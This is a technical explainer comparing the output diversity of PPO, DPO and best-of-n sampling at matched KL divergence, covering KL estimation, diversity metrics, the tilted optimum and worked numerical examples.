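# Output diversity of PPO, DPO and best-of-n sampling at matched KL divergence

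## The methods compared, and how KL and diversity are measured

A large language model writes by drawing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. Developers first train the model to predict text, then usually fine-tune it on example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). Many then add preference training, in which people or other models compare pairs of answers and the training makes answers like the winning ones more probable. This tends to make the answers better but also more alike. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) found this increase in similarity when they drew many answers to the same prompt.

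Researchers often rank preference-training methods by how much reward each one gains for a given KL divergence, measured in nats, from the model it started from, the reference model. This ranking does not account for variety, and a small example shows why that could matter. Suppose two models come from the same reference model, and the prompt asks for the opening line of a story. Model A now writes only one line, with slight variations in punctuation. The reference model wrote that line, in all its variations, 1% of the time. Model B now writes any of ten thousand quite different lines, which together also made up 1% of the reference model's output. Each model keeps the reference model's relative probabilities among the lines it still writes, and every line earns the same reward. A and B then have equal reward and equal KL divergence, ln 100 or about 4.6 nats. But sixteen samples from A would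 be near-copies of one another, while sixteen from B would almost always be different lines.

So do the methods that gain the most reward per nat produce models more like A or more like B?

### The objective, and three ways to pursue it

The methods share one goal, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

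Here x is a prompt, y a response, π the model in training and π_ref the reference model. E is the average over responses that π produces. The reward r usually comes from a reward model, a second network trained on the preference pairs so that the probability of y₁ beating y₂ is σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ is the logistic function. The penalty coefficient β sets how much staying near the reference matters relative to reward. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty is there to keep the model producing the kinds of text on which the reward model is accurate, and to stop it from collapsing onto a few high-reward answers. The exact optimum of the objective is the tilted distribution, obtained by multiplying each response's reference probability by exp(r/β) and normalising.

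According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the reference model is most often the instruction-tuned model. KL divergence from it therefore doesn't reflect any diversity the model lost in earlier fine-tuning.

**PPO** (proximal policy optimization) optimises this objective by trial and error, in a loop that *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes. The current model writes a response to a training prompt, and the reward model scores it. The algorithm subtracts a penalty from that score, equal to β times the log of how much likelier the response is under the current model than under the reference. It then makes responses with a better-than-expected penalised score more probable, while limiting how far one update can change the model. Another network, the value model, predicts the expected score. The loop then repeats with fresh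 responses, which makes PPO an online method. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is similar but has no value model, and instead compares each response with others to the same prompt. Both methods estimate the KL to the reference from samples, as the blog post *kl estimators* (2026) notes.

**DPO** (direct preference optimization) has no reward model and no sampling loop. Rafailov and colleagues start from the tilted distribution and solve it for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Preferences depend only on differences in reward, so the extra term cancels, and what remains is a loss on the language model itself:

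loss = −E[ log σ( β log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ) ]

where y_w is the winning response of a pair and y_l the losing one. Each training step raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, most strongly on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. In the standard version the pairs are a fixed set, so DPO is offline. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, showed that several variants share this form. They keep the difference between the two log-ratios and change only the function applied to it: DPO uses a logistic loss, IPO a squared loss and SLiC a hinge loss.

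**Best-of-n** does not train the language model. It draws n responses from the reference model, scores them with the reward model, and returns the highest-scoring one. Kirk and colleagues used n = 16. Selecting responses this way changes the output distribution, so best-of-n still has a KL divergence from the reference model. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the usual formula for this KL can exceed the true value.

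### Estimating KL

The KL for a prompt is the average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over the trained model's responses, and researchers average it again over prompts. They can't compute it exactly because there are infinitely many possible responses, so they usually estimate it by sampling. They draw responses from the trained model, add up the log-probabilities that each model gives the generated tokens, subtract the reference model's total from the trained model's, and average the differences.

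A model's KL has to be estimated from its own responses. According to PyTorch's documentation for one such estimator, *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, the result no longer estimates either direction of the KL if the tokens come from any other source. DPO's training code computes log-ratios at every step, but it does so on fixed preference pairs, so those numbers are not KL. Measuring a DPO model's KL requires sampling from it.

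Sampling also adds noise. The log-ratio of a single response can be negative, and so can the average of a few, although the true KL never is. A popular fix, which John Schulman proposed in 2020, adds π_ref/π − 1 to each log-ratio. The added term averages to zero and keeps each sample's estimate from being negative. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, tested the estimators on a small model, GPT-2, that they had trained with DPO to write positive film reviews. They used 512 prompts with 4,000 samples each. Plain averaging gave a KL of 6.76, with a standard deviation of 0.16 for estimates from one sample per prompt. Schulman's version gave 6.28, with a standard deviation of 2.54, because the added term becomes very large on rare samples, often negative reviews, that the reference model made far more probable than the trained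 model did. The estimator that Amini and colleagues proposed computes the exact KL over the whole vocabulary at each sampled position, and it gave 6.76 with a standard deviation of 0.11. Two papers could therefore report KLs half a nat apart for the same model because they used different estimators, and that difference is large enough to matter in most comparisons of methods.

Length is a bigger complication. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the log-ratio is a sum over tokens, and the KL of whole responses (sequence-level KL) is a sum of per-token terms. Amini and colleagues point out that each term, averaged over the possible next tokens, is itself a KL divergence and so cannot be negative. Longer responses therefore accumulate more KL. At 0.05 nats per token, a 100-token response has a KL of 5 nats and a 200-token response has 10, even though the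 model has moved equally far from the reference at each token. A method that makes responses longer will make the model look further from the reference.

DPO is prone to this. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) traces DPO's verbosity to the same sum over tokens, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes length as entangled with DPO's implicit reward. One remedy is to divide by length, which gives per-token KL when applied to the measurement. Both measures are valid, but two models with equal per-token KL can differ twofold in KL over whole responses, so a study has to state which measure it matched and, ideally, the response lengths.

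### Matching β is not matching KL

The same β setting leads to different KL divergences in different methods, so comparing two methods at the same β is not fair.

Best-of-n has no β, and the β values reported for other methods are not always on the same scale. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes DPO with the log-ratio averaged over tokens and β = 5. For a 100-token response, this is equivalent to β = 0.05 in the standard loss, which sums the log-ratio over tokens. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) sweeps DPO and GRPO over the same four values of β, from 0 to 1. At β = 0, GRPO has no KL penalty, whereas every term in the standard DPO loss becomes the constant log 2, which leaves nothing to learn from.

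Even among offline losses with the same scale, β does not determine KL. Tang and colleagues trained summarisation models with a range of losses and values of β for 20,000 steps, and tested a checkpoint every 2,000. At large β, the squared loss tended to give a smaller KL than DPO's logistic loss with the same β. KL also changed as a single run progressed. This is because an offline loss constrains the model only on the responses in its dataset, whereas KL depends on the responses the model would now produce. The loss can still decrease when the winner of a pair becomes less probable, provided that the loser's probability falls faster, and the lost probability then moves to other responses.

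Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, use measured KL from the SFT model as a common measure of budget across methods. They plot each checkpoint's performance against its KL and compare methods where the KL is equal. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) includes the budget in the optimisation problem, maximising reward subject to a KL of at most K. A matched-KL study of diversity would do the same, but also measure the diversity of each checkpoint's outputs.

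### Measuring diversity

Diversity can mean variety among many responses to one prompt (per-input) or among single responses to many prompts (across-input). Kirk and colleagues measured both by sampling 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. For per-input diversity, they scored each prompt's 16 responses as a set and averaged the scores. For across-input diversity, they took the first response to each prompt and scored those 500 as a single set. A model that always gives the same answer to a given prompt has no per-input diversity, but its answers may still vary a good deal across prompts.

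**Entropy** is computed from the model's probabilities. Token entropy is −Σ p log p over the possible next tokens, averaged over positions. Sequence entropy is the average of −log π(y|x) over whole responses, and like sequence KL it grows with length. Neither measures how much responses differ in meaning. For example, if a user asks whether to take a job, a model that outputs ten thousand equally likely wordings of "take it" has a sequence entropy of 9.2 nats, while one that outputs only "yes" or "no" with equal probability has 0.7 nats, even though only the second model's advice varies.

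**Distinct-n** counts the different n-grams (runs of n tokens) in a set of responses and divides by the total number of n-grams. Longer texts repeat words more, so they score lower even when nothing else about them has changed. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, corrected for this with expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams, or EAD. For single tokens it is

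EAD = N / ( V · [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C] )

where N is the number of distinct tokens, C the total number of tokens and V the size of the vocabulary. The denominator is the number of distinct tokens to expect if every token in the vocabulary were equally likely. A score near 0 means heavy repetition, and a score near 1 means a wide vocabulary for the length, as *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) puts it. On ten dialogue systems, EAD agreed better than plain distinct-n with crowdworkers' ratings of diversity: the rank correlation went from 0.42 to 0.62 on one dataset, though only from 0.62 to 0.65 on another.

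The correction has little effect when the set is small. With the 30,522-token vocabulary that Liu and colleagues used, 1,000 tokens of text give a denominator of about 984, so EAD is nearly the same as the uncorrected score. At 20,000 tokens the denominator is about 14,700, and the correction is substantial. Sixteen short summaries of one post are together much closer to 1,000 tokens than to 20,000. Liu and colleagues found that EAD still fell with length on Twitter text.

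**Self-BLEU** scores each response by its n-gram overlap with the others in the set, using BLEU, a measure from machine translation. High self-BLEU means low diversity. Like EAD, it measures only wording, so a set of paraphrases with little shared wording scores as diverse.

**Sentence-BERT distance** is meant to measure differences in meaning. A small network turns each response into a vector (an embedding), and the score is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between pairs of vectors. Many papers report it as semantic diversity. **NLI diversity** uses a natural language inference model, which classifies whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. Contradictions raise the score and implications lower it. This detects disagreement well, but two answers on unrelated subjects score lower than two that contradict each other, because unrelated answers neither imply nor contradict one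 another.

*The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) points out that the average distance between pairs of responses rises more and more slowly as variety grows. If a large sample falls into equal groups, identical within each group and wholly different between groups, going from 8 groups to 16 raises the average distance only from 0.875 to 0.938, but it doubles the paper's **Vendi score**. This score is the exponential of the Shannon entropy of the eigenvalues of an n-by-n table, which holds the similarity of every pair of responses divided by n. It gives an effective number of different responses, ranging from 1 for sixteen identical answers to 16 for sixteen with nothing in common. It still depends on the similarity function that the researcher picks, so a Vendi score built on word overlap measures variety in wording.

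Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 embedding-based measures on collections whose diversity they controlled. They varied how many topics a collection covered, how evenly it covered them and how far apart the topics were, then checked whether each measure ranked the collections correctly. Average pairwise distance, the Sentence-BERT type of measure, did so poorly on real text that they advise against it. The Vendi score reached an average rank correlation of 0.77 with the true order, and the best measure, Graph Entropy, reached 0.88. Each collection held 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, which is very different from sixteen answers to one prompt, so the result is a reason to treat Sentence-BERT distances with caution but not to reject them. Results also depended on the embedding model. Average pairwise distance was weak at detecting the number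 of topics with one model and reasonable with another, so Sentence-BERT figures from two papers that use different embedding models are not on a common scale.

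## Theory: how much diversity a given KL allows

Splitting the logarithm in the definition of KL shows how it relates to entropy:

KL( π ‖ π_ref ) = −Σ π(y) log π_ref(y) − H(π)

The trained model's KL divergence from the reference model plus H(π), its entropy over whole responses, equals the cross-entropy, which measures how improbable the trained model's responses are under the reference model. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses this identity to show that a KL penalty amounts to a bonus for entropy plus a bonus for responses likely under the reference model. Soft Preference Learning, a variant of DPO, weights the two bonuses separately.

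A given KL therefore fixes only the gap between cross-entropy and entropy. Suppose a prompt has four possible answers, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Here are two models that someone might train from it:

| Model | Probabilities | Cross-entropy | Entropy | KL |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Reference | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0 |
| First trained model | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 |
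| Second trained model | 0.29, then 0.71 shared equally | 1.74 | 1.38 | 0.36 |

Both trained models are 0.36 nats from the reference. The first always gives the common answer. The second moved probability towards the rare answers, so its entropy is higher than the reference's and close to the maximum for four answers (ln 4, or 1.39 nats).

The exception is a reference that is uniform over its options. The cross-entropy is then always the log of the number of options, so the entropy lost equals the KL for every method.

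Even then, KL doesn't determine what kind of variety disappears. Suppose the reference model answers a question about a job offer with "take it" or "turn it down" equally often, and words each answer in ten thousand equally likely ways. One trained model always answers "take it", in all ten thousand wordings. Another still gives both answers equally often but uses only half the wordings of each. Both have a KL of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, from the reference, and both have lost 0.69 of its 9.9 nats of entropy.

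A model can collapse onto one meaning at a KL equal to the negative log of that meaning's probability under the reference, which can be very small. Collapsing onto one exact string usually requires a much larger KL, because the cross-entropy can't be lower than the negative log-probability of the reference's most likely response. If that response has a probability of e⁻⁶⁰, a model at a KL of 10 nats must have at least 50 nats of sequence entropy, though it could still give the same advice every time.

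### The optimum that PPO and DPO share

The objective of PPO and DPO has only one optimum, so two methods that solved the same problem exactly could not differ in any of these ways. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives this optimum using a Lagrange multiplier to keep the probabilities summing to one. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero gives log π(y) = log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β + a constant, which is the tilted distribution.

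Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, rewrites the objective so that it also shows how far any other distribution falls short. If π* is the tilted distribution and Z its normalising constant, then for every π

E[r] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ) = β log Z − β · KL( π ‖ π* )

The last KL is zero only when π equals π*, so only π* maximises the penalised reward. Maximising this reward is therefore the same as minimising the KL from the trained model to π*.

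PPO optimises the left-hand side of this equation. DPO reaches the same optimum through the preference labels. If the labels follow the reward and the data cover every pair of responses, DPO's loss is lowest when β times the difference in log-ratios equals the difference in reward for every pair, which is true only of π*. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that adding a prompt-dependent amount to the reward leaves the optimum unchanged. They show that, under mild assumptions, a language model can express any reward up to such an amount, so DPO doesn't exclude any optimum by lacking a separate reward model. With the same reward, β and reference, perfect optimisation would give the two methods identical outputs and so identical diversity on every measure. In practice the rewards differ a little, because PPO's reward model and DPO's implicit reward can generalise differently from the same labels.

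Dymetman shows that a tilted distribution has a lower KL than any other distribution with the same average reward. The reward–KL frontier therefore consists of the tilted distributions for different values of β, and two methods on it at the same KL must have the same output distribution. A method off the frontier uses more KL than it needs for its reward. Dymetman's identities imply that this excess equals the method's KL from the tilted distribution with the same average reward.

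The two story-writing models A and B, one with a single opening line and the other with ten thousand, show how much diversity can differ at the same excess KL. Suppose that only their lines earn the top reward and that no line belongs to both. The lowest-KL way to earn that reward every time is to use all of these lines in the reference's proportions, which gives a KL of ln 50, or 3.9 nats. A and B are each at 4.6 nats, only 0.7 nats above the frontier, although one always uses the same opening line and the other rarely repeats one.

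### How entropy changes along the frontier

Dymetman describes how reward and KL change along the frontier. The formula for entropy below is derived here from the same ingredients and does not come from a paper. Let λ = 1/β, so that λ = 0 is the reference model and larger values mean a weaker penalty. For one prompt, the tilted distribution satisfies

log π_λ(y) = log π_ref(y) + λ r(y) − A(λ)

where A(λ) is the log of the normalising constant. Its first derivative is the average reward and its second is the variance of the reward, both under π_λ. Averaging log π_λ − log π_ref gives KL = λ E[r] − A(λ). Differentiating this cancels the two terms in E[r] and leaves

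dKL/dλ = λ Var(r)

The identity between KL and entropy gives H = −E[log π_ref] − KL. As λ grows, the average of any fixed quantity under π_λ changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward. So

dH/dλ = −λ Var(r) − Cov( r, log π_ref )

and dividing the second derivative by the first gives the entropy change per nat of KL:

dH/dKL = −1 − β · Cov( r, log π_ref ) / Var(r)

Entropy falls by exactly one nat per nat of KL when reward is uncorrelated with the reference's log-probabilities. It falls faster when reward favours answers that are likely under the reference, and more slowly when reward favours rare ones. If reward favours rare answers strongly enough, entropy rises.

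Both trained models in the four-answer table lie on a frontier of this kind, but for different rewards. With a reward of 1 for the common answer and 0 for the rest, the optimal policy approaches the first model as β approaches zero. This model loses 0.94 nats of entropy at a KL of 0.36 nats. With a reward of 1 for each rare answer and 0 for the common one, the optimal policy at β = 0.57 is the second model, which gains 0.44 nats of entropy.

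Early in training, a small KL doesn't guarantee a small loss of entropy. The formula implies that near the reference, entropy changes in proportion to λ, while KL grows with λ². In the four-answer example with the common answer rewarded, entropy falls by about 0.13 nats over the first 0.01 nats of KL.

The same arithmetic applies to small departures from the frontier. If the tilted optimum's log-probabilities vary mostly independently of reward, a model with a KL of δ from that optimum can differ from it in entropy by roughly s√(2δ), where s is the standard deviation of those log-probabilities across responses. If s were 10 nats, an excess KL of 0.1 nats, which could be too small to see on a reward–KL plot, would allow a difference of about 4.5 nats in sequence entropy.

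Response length also affects the covariance. Longer responses tend to have lower log-probabilities, so a reward that favours length tends to make the covariance negative. Sequence entropy may then stay level or rise because responses are longer, even if the model has become more predictable at each token.

### How DPO and PPO miss the optimum

In practice, the two methods fall short of π* for different reasons. DPO's loss constrains only the difference between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses, so it doesn't determine how much probability moves to responses outside the data.

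Take the four-answer reference again, with a dataset that contains only one pair: the common answer as winner and the second answer as loser. These three models have exactly the same DPO loss, because the winner is 28 times as likely as the loser in each:

| Winner | Loser | Two unseen answers | KL | Entropy |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.065, 0.065 | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.355, 0.355 | 0.62 | 1.14 |
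| 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.71, 0 | 1.11 | 0.65 |

Which policy DPO produces depends on how the network generalises and when training stops, so its outputs can be more or less diverse than those of the optimal policy. PPO is more constrained because it scores and penalises responses sampled from the current model, although it gets no direct feedback on responses the model never samples.

Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024) make a more specific prediction in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*. They argue that the two methods approach the optimum, π*, through opposite directions of KL. The reverse KL, KL( π ‖ π* ), averages over the trained model's responses, while the forward KL, KL( π* ‖ π ), averages over the optimum's. For example, if π* were the distribution (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) over four answers and a model gave only the first, the reverse KL would be 0.36 nats, but the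 forward KL would be infinite because π* gives some probability to answers that the model never gives.

For this reason researchers call the forward KL mass-covering and the reverse KL mode-seeking, where a mode is a region of high probability. Under the reverse KL, collapse onto one mode carries a finite penalty, such as the 0.36 nats above, and the penalty is small when the surviving mode already held most of the probability. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on aligning diffusion models, overstates this by describing the collapse as free of penalty.

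Dymetman's equation shows that PPO's objective minimises the reverse KL to π*. For DPO, Ji and colleagues consider a general version of the loss, with K responses per prompt and a reward model that assigns each response a share of the preference. They prove that if the responses come from the SFT model, the gradient of this loss becomes the gradient of the forward KL as K goes to infinity. Standard DPO uses only two responses and a single label for which one won, so it is far from the limit in which the theorem holds.

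The two directions also have the same minimum if the network can represent π* exactly, but Ji and colleagues argue that in practice it can't. A language model generates text one token at a time, whereas a reward model scores a finished response and can impose constraints that no such generator can match. A mass-covering fit then puts some probability on poor responses to cover all the good ones, and a mode-seeking fit leaves out some of the good ones.

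Their evidence on this point comes from GPT-2 large, trained to write positive continuations of film reviews. For one prompt, they drew 256 continuations from the SFT model and estimated how each trained model had reweighted them. The DPO model gave too much probability to continuations that were unlikely under the SFT model. Their own method, EXO, minimises the reverse KL without PPO's sampling loop. It matched the optimum closely among the likely continuations.

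If this holds in general, the KL–entropy identity predicts that, at equal KL, the model with more probability on responses that are unlikely under the reference has higher cross-entropy and therefore higher entropy. DPO would then have higher entropy than PPO, though some of the extra entropy might come from bad text.

*Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) says that DPO, like reinforcement learning, uses the mode-seeking reverse KL. This is correct for the penalty in their shared objective, which is the KL from the trained model to the reference. It can seem to contradict Ji and colleagues, but they are describing the KL between the trained model and the optimum.

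### Does the target cause the collapse, or the direction of KL?

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the optimum itself often lacks diversity, so a method that reached it perfectly would still collapse. Their main tool is the ratio between the probabilities of two responses under the tilted distribution. The normalising constant cancels, which leaves

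log( π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) ) = log( π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) ) + ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ) / β

If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy, a small difference in reward can make one far more likely than the other at the optimum. At β = 0.001, a difference of 0.1 makes the better response e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, times as likely. The other response still has a nonzero probability, but it will never be sampled in practice. Nonzero probability for every response therefore doesn't prevent mode collapse, although *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* treats it as a guarantee.

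If two responses earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model at every β. A correct but unusual solution therefore stays as rare relative to an equally rewarded common one as it was before training, even if the KL penalty is weakened. If one response has a higher reward but a lower reference probability, β determines which is more likely. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example with two good regions, one with reward 0.75 and a reference log-probability of −4.05, the other with reward 1 and −5.95. By the formula, the two are equally likely at β = 0.25/1.9, or about 0.13, and the trained distribution switched from the first region to the second between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

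They agree that the direction of KL matters when the model family is too simple to represent the target. For example, fitting a single Gaussian to a target with several peaks concentrates it on one peak under reverse KL and spreads it out under forward KL. A flexible categorical distribution recovers the whole target under either direction, and GX-Chen and colleagues place large language models in this flexible group. *Revisiting Generative Policies* (2024) is more cautious about diffusion and flow models, which are also expressive, and says the two directions may still lead to different performance for them.

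Replacing the penalty with a forward KL to the reference changes the training target, but doesn't turn training into a forward-KL fit either. GX-Chen and colleagues show that probability under the new target is proportional to π_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where Λ is a constant above the highest reward. This target can also be narrow or broad, depending on β. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared the two penalties on mathematics training and found that the reverse KL worked better, probably because the forward KL kept entropy higher than was useful. The different target could explain the higher entropy as well as mass-covering could.

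The algebra is sound, but one of GX-Chen and colleagues' experiments doesn't quite fit it. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to print either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. The tilted optimum therefore keeps the reference's ratio of 1s to 2s. In all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty, the model ended up giving only one answer, usually 1, which the starting model preferred. If that preference was strong, the optimum explains the runs that ended on 1, but it can't explain a run that ended on 2, because it never reverses a preference between equally rewarded answers. Something in training must have moved such a run away from the optimum.

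The paper's remedy, MARA, raises the reward of good but unusual responses until the target gives all good responses equal probability. In many runs, the model then printed 1 and 2 about equally often. On open-ended chat prompts, the average number of functionally distinct answers was 3.96 with GRPO and 4.14 or 4.62 with MARA, depending on the direction of the KL penalty. Embedding-based semantic diversity stayed at about 0.19, below the starting model's 0.22. The methods were not compared at matched KL.

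The best evidence for the mode-seeking explanation comes from an experiment that kept the target fixed and changed only the divergence. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. Their target was the starting model's own distribution restricted to correct proofs, which is also the limit of the tilted distribution as β approaches zero. They varied the training divergence with a parameter α, from the forward KL at α = 0 to the reverse KL at α = 1. At α = 0.25, the model solved more problems within 256 attempts than any other method they tested. At α of 0.995 or more, it matched reinforcement learning on single attempts but solved fewer problems within 256.

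The choice of divergence affects the diversity of a large language model even when the target is the same. But the settings also differed in single-attempt success, which is the average reward here, so this isn't a comparison at equal reward or equal KL. The strength of the penalty also mattered, as GX-Chen and colleagues would predict. GRPO with no KL penalty solved fewer problems within 256 attempts, and GRPO with β = 0.1 largely avoided that loss.

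PPO and DPO share a target, so a narrow target can't by itself make one more diverse than the other at the same KL and reward. Any such difference must come from how each method departs from the target.

Dymetman built an example of such a miss that is small enough to compute exactly. There are 27 possible three-token sequences, and a sequence earns reward if its first and last tokens match. The trained model conditions only on the previous token, so it can't represent the target. As β shrank, the trained model's entropy fell from 3.1 nats to 0.04, although the target's was about 2.0. A forward-KL fit within the same restricted family stayed much closer to the target's spread, but only 39% of its sequences earned reward, compared with 35% for the reference.

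Dymetman then gave the model both earlier tokens as input, so it could represent the target exactly. Gradient descent from the reference still collapsed at small β. Starting from a model trained at a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse. So even a model that can represent the target may lose its diversity, depending on the path training takes. Kruszewski and colleagues propose a similar test for language models, raising α gradually during training and checking whether the final model keeps more variety than one trained at the high value from the start.

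## Best-of-n sampling: its KL and its diversity

The reference model, the reward and n exactly determine the output distribution of best-of-n sampling, because there is no training run that could stray from its target. The distribution's KL and entropy can therefore be calculated.

For a response y, let F(y) be the probability that one draw from the reference model scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. Beirami and colleagues, in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, show that if no two responses have the same reward, best-of-n returns y with probability

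π_n(y) = F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n

The first term is the probability that none of the n draws scores higher than y. The second term subtracts the probability that every draw scores lower than y. If responses tie, the formula gives the probability of returning some response with that reward. Breaking ties at random then keeps the reference's proportions among the tied responses, as the tilted distribution also does.

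The usual KL formula needs a further assumption, that every single response is rare. F(y) and F⁻(y) then differ only by the tiny amount π_ref(y), and the expression above is very nearly n F(y)^(n−1) π_ref(y). Write u for F(y), the response's reward quantile, so that a response with u = 0.9 beats 90% of what the reference model writes. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of each response by n u^(n−1), and the log-ratio is log n + (n−1) log u. The quantile of a single reference draw is uniform between 0 and 1, so the winner's quantile is the largest of n uniform numbers. The average of log u for the winner is −1/n, which gives

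KL = log n − (n−1)/n

This comes to 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 3.17 for n = 64. Reaching 10 nats would take about 60,000 draws per answer, so in practice a comparison with PPO or DPO at matched KL is limited to a few nats.

### Why the formula is only an upper bound

Beirami and colleagues prove that the true KL never exceeds the value given by this formula and can be far below it. Their simplest example has two equally likely responses, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the worse one with probability 2^−n, so the true KL is 0.46 nats at n = 4 and can never exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.84 nats at n = 16 and keeps growing with n. A reward–KL plot that uses the formula puts best-of-n too far to the right, which makes the method look worse than it is. Several published plots, including those of Gao and colleagues, use the formula.

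The formula gives the exact KL between the distribution of the winner's reward quantile and a uniform distribution. When one response is common, or several responses tie, many quantiles lead to the same result. Merging outcomes cannot increase a KL, so the formula is an upper bound on the KL of best-of-n sampling. Mroueh (2024) extended the bound to rewards with ties in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*.

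The formula's error is negligible for long answers with distinct rewards. Beirami and colleagues bound it by 2n(n−1)δ, where δ is the probability of the reference's most likely response. If δ is one in a million, the error at n = 16 is below 0.0005 nats. But the formula was loose even at n of about 20 when they asked Gemma 9B, a small language model, for the capital of France. They propose an estimator that also uses the reference probability of the returned response, and it followed the true KL closely in their tests.

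That estimator assumes distinct rewards, so it doesn't apply when the reward only marks answers as right or wrong. If half of the reference model's solutions to a maths problem are correct, the KL of best-of-n cannot exceed log 2, however long and varied the solutions are.

### How close best-of-n comes to the best trade-off

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, measure success by win rate, the probability that a method's response beats a fresh draw from the reference. For best-of-n this is n/(n+1). They prove that the highest win rate at a given KL belongs to a tilted distribution that uses the quantile u as its reward. Their formulas give these values:

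| n | KL | Best-of-n win rate | Highest possible win rate |
|--|--|--|--|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% | 67.6% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.12% | 94.13% |

The result assumes that rewards are continuous, without ties, and that the same reward is used to select responses and to decide which response wins. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, relax the second assumption. They show that best-of-n still achieves the optimal true win rate if the reward model rarely misorders pairs of typical reference responses and n is well chosen. If n is too large, best-of-n selects responses that score highly because of the reward model's errors.

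Two methods with nearly the same win rate and KL can still differ in diversity. Beirami and colleagues give an example with three responses, whose reference probabilities are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 from worst to best. They note that the best-of-n and win-rate-optimal distributions can look very different although their win rates are strikingly close. Working out the entropies for n = 4 shows how much this matters:

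| Distribution | Worst | Middle | Best | KL | Win rate | Entropy |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| Reference | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 | 50.0% | 0.90 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 71.7% | 0.69 |
| Optimal tilt | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 72.4% | 0.82 |

At the same KL, best-of-4 loses about three times as much entropy as the optimal tilt (0.21 nats versus 0.07), and its win rate is less than one percentage point lower.

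The difference arises because best-of-n does more to avoid poor responses than to favour the very best. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) shows that best-of-n is the exact optimum of a KL-penalised objective with β = 1/(n−1). Without ties or repeated draws, the reward in that objective is log u, which drops steeply towards the bottom of the ranking and is nearly flat at the top.

### Distance from the tilted distribution

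PPO and DPO target the tilted distribution for the original reward, not for log u. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) show in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* that, when rewards are distinct, the best-of-n distribution exactly equals a tilted distribution for the original reward if and only if a reference response's shortfall from the highest reward is exponentially distributed. If the average shortfall is s, the two match at every n, with β = s/(n−1). A real reward model could satisfy this condition only approximately.

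Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) proved in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that best-of-n and the tilted distribution converge as responses get longer, assuming independent tokens and a reward that adds up over them. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extended this to tokens that depend on earlier ones through a Markov chain. Their theorem has two limits that matter for diversity. It shows only that the KL per token between the two distributions vanishes, so the KL over a whole response could still be sizeable. It also requires n to grow exponentially with length. At 0.05 nats per token, a 200-token response needs an n of about 22,000.

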